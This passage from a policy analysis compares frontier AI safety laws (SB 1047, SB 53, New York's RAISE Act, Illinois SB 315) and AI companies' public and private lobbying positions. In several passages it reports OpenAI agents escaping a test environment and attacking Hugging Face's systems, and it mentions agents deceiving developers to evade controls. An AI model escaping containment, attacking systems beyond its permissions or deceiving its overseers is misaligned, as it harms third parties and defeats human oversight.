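Too few qualified auditors may want to do the Illinois audits, a risk that hourly estimates don't include. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI lists this among the objections to the original New York bill. OSHA ran into the same problem after 1988, when it allowed factories to use a sensor that starts a power press automatically, provided that an outside body regularly certified the machine. The agency expected factories to save about $182 million a year from higher productivity. But the Office of Technology Assessment found that almost none had adopted the sensor by 1994, because potential certifiers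 feared lawsuits and saw too little profit. AI developers can probably pay auditors far more than press operators could, and several have already promised to hire some. The fees those auditors charge and the liability they accept will be better evidence about Illinois than any current forecast.

Even good spending records would not show what these laws cost, because leading developers tested their models before any law required it. For instance, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model. Mondaq's *New Era of Compliance in the EU for Large General-Purpose AI Models* notes that this matches measures in the EU code, which Anthropic signed. But Anthropic might have limited access without the code, in which case the cost of doing so would not be a cost of regulation.

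Compliance may also become cheaper as AI does more of the work. *Automated Compliance* (2026), from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that legislators could write laws that take effect only once AI can largely automate compliance. Automation would reduce the cost of paperwork much more than the cost of delaying a release. The public would also go without the rule until then, which would be strange if the same AI capabilities also increase the danger.

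### Leaving California or Europe

Mueller also predicted that start-ups would find it easier to set up outside Europe, and opponents of state AI laws have said the same about California. Moving saves a company money only if the law stops applying when it moves. Morrison Foerster addressed its advice on the RAISE Act to companies that develop foundation models and do business in New York, wherever they are based. A developer that moved its offices to Texas would gain little unless it also gave up its customers in New York.

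At the costs forecast so far, leaving a state would cost a developer more than complying with its safety rules. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, 5% of it from New York, would lose $500 million a year to avoid about $500,000 of work. Davis Wright Tremaine expects developers to keep operating in California, New York and Illinois, and considers the three states' laws a national standard in practice. This is also a forecast, but it fits the companies' incentives. Those incentives could change if a state exposed developers to very large damages or could block a release.

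A company could keep its customers in California and still move researchers or build its next laboratory elsewhere. Whether SB 53 has caused any such move is an open question. A company's announcement would not settle it, because taxes, housing and electricity prices also affect where companies expand. A better test would compare moves before and after the law, and compare frontier developers with technology companies the law does not cover.

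Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in July 2025, citing "legal uncertainties", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. The code is voluntary and the Act applies to Meta anyway, so refusing did not mean leaving the market. Besides signing documents, OpenAI reported an incident to the EU's AI Office after its models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and compromised part of another company's systems, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

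A threat to hold a model back from Europe is more believable than a threat to leave, because a company can withhold a single product and reverse the decision later. It is not yet clear how often the AI Act has led companies to do this. A late European launch would support the forecast only if the AI Act caused the delay, rather than privacy law, competition law or a shortage of computing capacity.

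## What AI companies say in public, in filings and in private

AI companies have threatened to withhold a model from Europe, but they have also asked for regulation. Since 2023 their leaders have asked for licences, warned against requiring approval before release, and then asked for limits again. The companies' written comments to agencies and the drafts they give legislators are more specific than their leaders' speeches, and sometimes ask for something different.

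### Positions from 2023 to 2026

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most powerful models and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, endorsed licensing the same month. Google preferred to leave the work to existing agencies. Two years later Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman about a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval, and Altman said it would be "disastrous".

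The two answers don't flatly contradict each other, since licensing a developer is different from approving every product, and Cruz had chosen an unflattering description. But both systems require a company to seek permission, and by 2025 OpenAI was no longer calling for the agency. Politics had also changed, as President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety and invited ideas for an AI Action Plan meant to secure American dominance in AI.

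In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI asked for relief from state laws for developers that worked voluntarily with the federal government, and for freedom to train on copyrighted material. Google's submission asked for one federal framework in place of state laws. Anthropic's asked for tighter export controls on chips and more government capacity to test models for national security risks, but did not propose blocking the release of models that failed those tests.

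The table summarises the main positions. Those for late 2026 come mostly from VandeHei and Allen.

| Company | 2023–2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licences for the most powerful models | Relief from state laws; no prior approval | Shared limits on superintelligence |
| Anthropic | Testing and audits of powerful models | Government testing; opposed a ten-year moratorium on state laws | Federal law based on five principles |
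| Google DeepMind | Oversight by existing agencies (Google) | One federal framework in place of state laws (Google) | Global pact to keep humans in control of AI |
| Microsoft | Licences for the most powerful models | Lobbyists acting for it supported the moratorium | "No path forward without regulation" |
| Meta | Freedom to publish model weights | Federal override of state laws; refused to sign the EU code | Agreed to hire outside safety auditors |
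| xAI | Elon Musk signed a call for a six-month pause and supported SB 1047 | Signed only the safety chapter of the EU code | Musk backed Amodei's call to slow down |

Meta's position has changed the least. VandeHei and Allen's list of executives who called for limits or regulation around November 30, 2026, included nobody from Meta.

Many employees took a position before their employers did. More than 1,100 people at AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published on July 28, 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive used the same phrase six weeks later.

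### Amodei's two essays

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had started to help build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), which Amodei thought had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Amodei accepted that the attack had hurt nobody and done very little economic damage, but feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

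The essay proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

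The November essay turned to legislation. Amodei wanted a federal law with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators embedded in the companies
- a speed limit on recursive self-improvement
- a way of pacing the frontier as a whole

The speed limit, the easiest of these to quantify, would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Suppose a lab finishes a model every 120 days and relies on each one to build its successor. A 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 210 days, so the lab would produce about 1.7 models a year instead of 3. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

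Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait, which would reduce the same hypothetical lab's output only to about 2.7 models a year. The gap between 14 days and 60 follows from Amodei's argument that a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, while a law would slow them all.

The company also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called this "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay is better evidence of sincerity than an essay because it could let competitors catch up, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have been ready to start on time. Investors did not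 seem to mind. Parekh noted that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, although the rise may have had other causes.

Amodei still rejects a pause. In the November essay, he called stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In the September essay, he also explained that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could have learned little from studying them.

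### Altman, Hassabis and the others

OpenAI published a memo, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to prove that their safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman added that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and as people became more capable.

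A 60-day period is easy to verify, but a limit on intelligence requires an agreed way to measure how far a model exceeds people. An earlier OpenAI proposal, the framework it put forward in June 2026, had a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the framework specified preemption of state laws far more fully than measurement methods, thresholds or the bodies that would assess models. If Congress had enacted the finished parts first, the states would have lost their powers before the federal system could work.

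Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in an interview that there was no way forward without regulation. Musk and Hassabis had already backed the direction of Amodei's September essay, and Altman had agreed with it within hours. These statements support regulation in general but don't commit any company to supporting a particular clause.

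Supporting regulation in general terms costs a company little when a law is unlikely to pass. Suppose a law would cost a developer $500 million, and a speech in favour of it raises the chance of passage by one percentage point. The expected cost of the speech is $5 million, and the company might gain more than that in goodwill. The expected cost of support will rise if Congress gets close to a vote. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), this change is expected to start in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

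### The charge of fear-mongering

Critics have accused the labs of exaggerating danger for gain since at least 2023. That year, the investor Marc Andreessen called the fear of AI a moral panic in the essay that compared chief executives to bootleggers. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by name of "massive corporate lobbying" aimed at regulatory capture. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments, and that governments should start discussing superintelligent systems well before anyone builds them.

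LeCun repeated the charge in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model Claude to automate most of a spying campaign. He replied to a worried senator that people who wanted regulatory capture were using "dubious studies" to scare everyone, so that governments would regulate open models out of existence.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had made a similar accusation a month earlier, writing that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company, admitted he was afraid of what AI was becoming. Amodei answered that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. Sacks later objected that only big labs can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan, an argument that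 does not depend on whether the danger is real.

On September 14, 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the executives' warnings as meeting "political intransigence" in Washington. Two weeks later, the executives' companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, so Trump's remark was a poor predictor of what his administration did next.

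The charge combines a claim about the size of the risk with a claim about motive, and evidence for one does little to support the other, because a lab could profit from a true warning. The accusers also had something to gain, since Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups and Meta was publishing its models' weights when LeCun worked there. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had kept arguing for regulation even when this led to accusations of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture.

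The accusation of hype deserves a little more attention than it usually gets, because a warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power. Companies can answer the accusation by making predictions that could prove wrong. Amodei's forecast about swarms of agents comes due between March and September 2027, but it will be hard to score because he predicted only what a swarm might become capable of if developers did not add the necessary safeguards.

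By late 2026, the warnings were also harder to describe as one company's scheme against its rivals, because most of those rivals were issuing similar warnings. A law might still benefit the leading labs as a group, depending on which companies it exempts.

### Studies of industry influence

To get beyond individual quotations, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked their 17 policy experts in 2024 how industry influences AI policy, and counted the interviews in which each channel came up. The table below gives their counts, along with a last column that is not from their study.

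| Channel | What it means | Interviews | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influencing which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 | Speeches and reports, but rarely their effect |
| Advocacy | Trying to persuade officials directly | 13 | Lobbying reports and published comments |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 | Statements of funding |
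| Information management | Controlling what officials learn | 9 | Very little without a leak |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials deferring to prestigious people | 7 | Almost nothing |
| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 | Published articles |

These counts measure how often experts thought of a channel, not how much influence it has. They also predate the disputes of 2025 and 2026. The study is still useful as a list of channels to examine, and it suggests that the best-documented channels are not necessarily the most important.

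Public comments on proposed federal rules are unusually well documented. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues used them to test a theory called information capture, which holds that companies gain control over regulators by submitting more technical material than anyone else can. They collected 2,664 comments from 40 federal dockets, the public files for proposed rules and requests for information. They excluded copies from mass campaigns and comments shorter than two pages, which came mostly from individuals. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then checked samples by hand.

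Business commenters supplied less evidence than most other organisations. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. At the same length, the other groups compared with it as follows:

| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 times | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 times | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 times | 8.6 |
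| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 times | 6.7 |
| Individuals | 0.62 times | 2.5 |

The difference was greatest for research articles, which universities cited at about eight times the rate of businesses. Businesses relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, but did not cite significantly more research. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies describe their experience and leave the legal arguments to their trade associations.

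The researchers also expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health policy, but they found no reliable difference. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 54.8% of all self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade groups. Preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed, made up 64% of businesses' citations to their own research, compared with 38.5% for universities, though the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

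This is fairly good evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with citations. It is weaker evidence about their influence, because the business category includes far more than frontier developers, and a count of citations misses a company's own unpublished test results, which a regulator may value more. Tran and colleagues could not measure whether the comments changed any rule, but they cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. They also point out that industry has large advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

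*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, including the one at which Altman proposed licences. The 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach argues that their stories about progress made some forms of regulation seem infeasible or even anti-American. However, Senate committees choose their own witnesses, and the last hearing featured industry insiders who had become critics of the companies. A witness list is also weak evidence of whom the senators believed.

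Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety work to avoid regulation. Sacks makes the more usual accusation, that labs use talk of safety to bring regulation about. In Yew and Judge's account, a company may use techniques such as encryption or synthetic data, which it presents as protecting privacy, to place its data outside the scope of existing law. Or it may offer evaluations, alignment methods and open model releases as reasons for regulators to rely on voluntary standards that industry controls.

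Safety work could weaken oversight in the way they describe, but it can also strengthen it. Legislators can't require an evaluation that nobody knows how to perform, and the state laws of 2025 and 2026 drew on safety frameworks that developers had already written. A useful test is whether a company objects when a legislature tries to make its voluntary practice compulsory, which would fit the theory. Anthropic promised to accept embedded evaluators voluntarily and then asked in both essays for a law requiring them, which counts against applying the theory to that practice.

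### Requests that became public by accident

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been giving to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The labs could pay those evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. The draft would also preempt some state laws.

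The word "imminent" matters here because it could exclude risks that are foreseeable and enormous. Suppose evaluators find that a model could guide a trained biologist through making a dangerous virus, but that gathering the materials would take a year. The developer's lawyers could argue that the risk was not imminent, and the model could stay on sale while the biologist worked on the virus.

In June Anthropic had publicly asked for power to block dangerous models "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals" in Congress. Critics thought the draft did the opposite. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes it as much weaker than the bipartisan FRONTIER Act. The June proposal had also said that regulation should prevent government overreach, so a narrow trigger had some basis in the company's public statements. An Anthropic spokesperson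 said the draft represented the June proposals.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the draft by saying it put those proposals into bill form for a few offices that had asked what that would look like. He said it left out some things the company wanted, in part because Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that a company circulating a bill is showing legislators what it would accept, whatever else it might prefer. That is a fair point about negotiation, because staff who see a weak opening offer have little reason to expect the company to fight for a stronger law.

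On December 7, Amodei said that he had not read the text and that the team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). If so, a company's public and private positions can differ unintentionally because its lobbyists and chief executive are working on different documents, although legislators would still have received the weaker request.

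Anthropic's public position on preemption has also shifted. In June it accepted that a federal law at least as strict as state laws could displace them, according to The Decoder. By November 30 Amodei wanted federal law to be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. The October backlash and the midterm elections may each have contributed, but the available statements don't show how much either mattered.

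OpenAI's lobbying also differed from its public statements. In June 2023, Time magazine reported that the company had lobbied European officials to soften the AI Act while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. Time cited a 2022 paper, obtained through a request for official documents, in which OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. A company can consistently want rules for future superintelligence and lighter treatment for the product it sells today. But people who heard only Altman's speeches would have misjudged what OpenAI was asking for.

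In American lobbying reports, companies must disclose how much they spend, which issues and bills they lobby on, and which chambers or agencies they contact. They do not have to disclose whether they support a bill, which official they met or what they asked for, so a lobbyist who wants to strengthen an audit requirement can file the same report as one who wants to delete it.

Leaks fill some of this gap, but unevenly. Anthropic's draft attracted months of criticism because someone gave it to a reporter, and the public doesn't know what Google, Meta or OpenAI gave the same offices that autumn. Ranking the companies by the private requests that have become public would therefore penalize whichever one had the most leaks. Conversations leave even less evidence than drafts. If a lobbyist persuades a senator's aide in conversation to leave audits out of a bill, there is no earlier version to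 compare with the final text, and the aide may remember the omission as his own idea.

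## State frontier AI laws, provision by provision

Few records exist of what lobbyists say to legislators, but legislatures publish a bill's text at each stage. Several companies also put their requests about state AI bills in signed letters, so we can compare what they asked for with what legislators changed.

### Five texts compared

California's legislature passed SB 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024, and the governor vetoed it a month later. Later state laws kept its threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped much of its enforcement. The table compares the bill's final text, from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), with SB 53, its successor in California; two versions of New York's RAISE Act; and Illinois's SB 315. The New York versions are the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which legislators passed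 in June 2025, and its *S. 8828*, which replaced that act in 2026. The Illinois terms come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE as passed (2025) | RAISE as amended (2026) | SB 315 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations costing over $100 million | 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million in revenue | 10^26 operations costing over $100 million | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
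| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
| Liability | State could sue for damages | No new liability for harm | No private right to sue | No private right to sue | No private right to sue |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
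| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | No | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in danger | Same as amended RAISE |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
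| Whistleblower protection | Yes, including contractors | Yes | No | No | Yes, with an anonymous internal channel |

For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation, 100 times SB 53's maximum of $1 million. At its August 2026 revenue rate, Anthropic would take in $1 million in about eight minutes.

Laws with similar reporting deadlines can require different reports, because the later laws define an incident more narrowly. This change could matter more than the difference between 72 hours and 15 days. SB 1047 and the June 2025 version of RAISE covered any theft of a model's weights that demonstrably increased the risk of a catastrophe. The amended RAISE Act and SB 315 cover a theft only if it results in death or injury. If criminals copied a model that can help design a pathogen but had not yet used it, the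 developer would have had three days to tell the state under the June text, but the theft alone would not require a report under the amended one. An attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in July 2026, which hurt nobody, might count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls.

### Anthropic's requests and the August 2024 amendments

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support SB 1047, but would if legislators made all the changes it proposed. The bill would have let the state sue a developer over an inadequate safety plan even if nobody had suffered harm. Anthropic thought the science was too young for officials to judge such plans, and said it had found its own framework ambiguous in many places when first applying it to a product launch. It wanted companies to design and publish their own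 plans and be honest about following them. Under its proposal, a developer whose inadequate plan contributed to a catastrophe would share liability.

Wiener amended the bill in mid-August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of a nonprofit that supported the bill, describes the changes. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the text that passed.

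| Anthropic's request | Did SB 1047 change? |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | Yes, though an existing agency took over some of its powers |
| Before any harm, punish only dishonesty, a missing plan or imminent danger | Partly: fines required harm or imminent risk, but the state could still seek court orders earlier |
| Count the quality of a safety plan when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Yes |
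| Remove the penalty of perjury | Yes |
| Drop rules on uniform pricing of computing power and models | Yes |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | No |
| Narrow the whistleblower rules | Slightly, for contractors |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident, not 72 hours | No |
| Delete the open-ended category of "other grave harms" | No |

Wiener said publicly that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic "and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). Sponsors seldom name the companies they accommodate, so this is unusually good evidence of Anthropic's influence. But other companies influenced the amendments too. Andreessen Horowitz had also attacked the new regulator and the perjury clause by August 2, about two weeks before the amendments, and the news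 report *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August* described the concessions as an effort to appease OpenAI, Meta and Google.

The amendments also made parts of the bill stricter. Developers would have to publish their audit reports, with redactions, and auditors would have to follow binding state rules. In an earlier analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed that audits start in 2028, but the final bill started them in 2026.

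The July letter also counts against the theory that Anthropic wants regulation to hinder competitors. The company asked for a procedure for the state to raise the threshold, and for a higher limit on how much a company could spend adapting someone else's model before the law applied. Both requests favoured smaller companies, as Amodei has claimed.

In Anthropic's August letter to Governor Newsom (2024), Amodei placed the amended bill about halfway between the original and the company's proposal. He thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was "not certain of this". The letter helped Wiener more than opposition would have, but it fell short of the support Anthropic had promised if all its proposed changes were adopted.

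### Who still opposed SB 1047

Google and Meta continued to oppose the bill. Meta, which published its models' weights, objected especially to holding developers responsible for what others did with their models. On August 21 OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener that the federal government should regulate frontier models because chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security. It also warned of a patchwork of state laws and of engineers leaving California. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because OpenAI objected mainly to who would enforce the safety plans and hardly at all to what they required.

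OpenAI's argument depended on the federal government overseeing frontier AI instead of the states. The company cited President Biden's executive order and AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House, but President Trump revoked the order five months later. By May 2026, OpenAI was supporting a state law on the same subject.

Opposition also came from outside the main AI developers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature and asked Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047 (*U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). In a letter to the Assembly's speaker, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that amendments had improved the bill but still saw "substantial problems" with its basic design. The Assembly nevertheless passed it by 49 to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9 (Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*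 and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*).

### Disputed claims about prison and start-ups

The original bill required developers to certify safety information under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, wrote in a letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate" misuse (quoted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento*, 2024). Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) made a narrower claim in *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, warning that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new regulator could lead to jail. Wiener answered both firms in an open letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024).

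Y Combinator's claim was wrong, because perjury requires a wilfully false statement, and a developer who fails to foresee a misuse has not lied about it. In its August 2 reply to Wiener, a16z (2024) accepted he was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. But it raised the more reasonable objection that executives would have to swear to uncertain judgments about risk, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates less informative. Anthropic asked for the same deletion without predicting that anyone would go to prison, so we can't tell whether that prediction was needed to get it.

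a16z also claimed that even early-stage start-ups routinely passed the $100 million threshold. Its evidence was that many had raised more than that from investors, but the bill counted only the computing cost of training a single model. A start-up that raised $150 million and trained three models for $30 million each would have been exempt. The letter itself identified only three existing models above the lower threshold for adapted models, and they came from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

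The firm's objection was stronger for start-ups that build on other companies' models, because the bill's rules for modified copies were hard to follow. The August amendments resolved most of this problem by exempting anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing to adapt an existing model, and no agency could lower that figure.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, but the reasons he gave mostly differed from the opponents' (Newsom, 2024). He faulted the bill for covering only the largest models. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, disagreeing with those who thought California had no role in regulating national security risks. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act, and that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public.

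Some of his other points were closer to the industry's. He worried that the bill would curtail innovation, and complained that it set strict standards regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Andreessen Horowitz had similarly argued that regulation normally begins when a product reaches consumers.

Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 a year later casts doubt on some of his stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 uses the same compute threshold and reserves its main duties for even fewer companies. It also regulates the developers of models and not the businesses that use them, as MultiState (2025) pointed out. If he had vetoed SB 1047 mainly for its scope, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. SB 53 lacked SB 1047's liability, release ban and audits, so he probably objected more to how strict SB 1047 was. Companies had also fought those provisions hardest, though by 2025 Newsom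 had an expert report to rely on as well.

### SB 53 and the requests that returned

Newsom had commissioned that report immediately after the veto. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the experts who led the work. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the report's recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had vetoed, but included no serious discussion of liability. Wiener based SB 53 on the report, and *California SB 53* (2025) cites it in its findings. In those findings, the Legislature also concedes Newsom's earlier point, stating that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

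SB 53 closely resembles the first two parts of Anthropic's July 2024 proposal. Companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in an analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what they disclose. The law even includes the 15-day reporting deadline that Wiener had refused in 2024.

SB 53 omits the third part of Anthropic's proposal, shared liability after a catastrophe. Anthropic had offered this liability in exchange for lighter enforcement beforehand, and the companies got the lighter enforcement without it. In his August 2024 letter, Amodei had warned that transparency alone could let companies adopt very weak practices and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53 fines companies that break their own frameworks, but a weak framework contains few commitments to break.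 Anthropic nevertheless endorsed the bill in September 2025.

By then legislators had also deleted SB 53's requirement for audits starting in 2030. They did so in late August, when they also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Transformer reported that companies were complaining about paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws, mostly in private to Wiener's office. Lobbying may well have removed the audits, but there is no signed letter in the available record requesting the deletion. Anthropic probably did not ask for it, since Amodei's 2024 letter had recommended third-party auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable.

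On August 11, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, publicly asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Signatories to the code must write safety frameworks but need not publish them in full, so his proposal could have freed OpenAI from the main duty in SB 53. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, suspected that the company simply wanted fewer bills.

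SB 53 did not exempt companies that sign the EU code. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that all three state laws let developers comply by meeting a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent. That meets part of OpenAI's request, but a voluntary agreement with an agency does not qualify. Legislators who expected Congress to act might have added the clause without being asked.

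### OpenAI's subpoenas to critics

While legislators were considering SB 53, OpenAI used its lawsuit with Elon Musk to demand documents from several nonprofits that had criticised the company. One was Encode, a small group that supported the bill and had filed a brief in the Musk case. In October 2025, Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy had served him with a subpoena at home, and that it asked for his private communications about SB 53.

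OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that the company wanted to know who was funding groups that had taken Musk's side. Encode's brief gave OpenAI some reason to ask about funding from Musk, but it is harder to see why OpenAI needed messages about a state safety bill for a dispute over its corporate structure. A subpoena can also cost a small nonprofit a lot in legal fees, which might discourage others from campaigning.

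The subpoenas do not appear to have changed SB 53. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, before most of the public had heard about the subpoenas, and their disclosure then embarrassed OpenAI. Any deterrent effect would come later, if nonprofits held back criticism, and would be very hard to measure.

### New York's two rounds of cuts

The RAISE Act lost provisions in the legislature and then at the governor's request. The original version, printed by the New York State Senate in March 2025, required annual audits, protected whistleblowers and set fines of up to 5% of a developer's spending on computing to train its frontier models. Before passing the bill in June, legislators removed the audits and the whistleblower section, replaced the percentage with fixed amounts, and made it harder to hold a developer responsible when someone else used its model to do harm.

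For a developer that had spent $1 billion training frontier models, the maximum fine for a first violation fell in two steps:

- March 2025: $50 million
- June 2025: $10 million
- 2026 amendments: $1 million

Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, sent drafts to the leading AI companies before introducing it. He told Transformer that some companies gave "very substantive engagement", while venture capital groups chose not to suggest changes and later paid to fight the bill. When Bores later ran for Congress, an industry-funded super PAC opposed him. We don't know which companies, if any, asked for the cuts made before June.

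Trade associations including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress then asked Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. According to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, the American Innovators Network, a group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, ran advertisements against the bill and gave voters a form letter to send Hochul.

After this lobbying, Hochul proposed to scale back the RAISE Act. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* reports that she signed the original text in December in exchange for a promise that legislators would make her changes the following year. The National Law Review advised companies to prepare for the promised amendments, because the text she signed would never take effect in that form.

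The amendments replaced the whole article with one modelled on California's. They removed the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, and the section on violations no longer mentions injunctions (court orders to stop doing something). They also exempted developers without large revenues from the main duties. Transformer had said the June text would probably cover labs with no product to sell, such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence.

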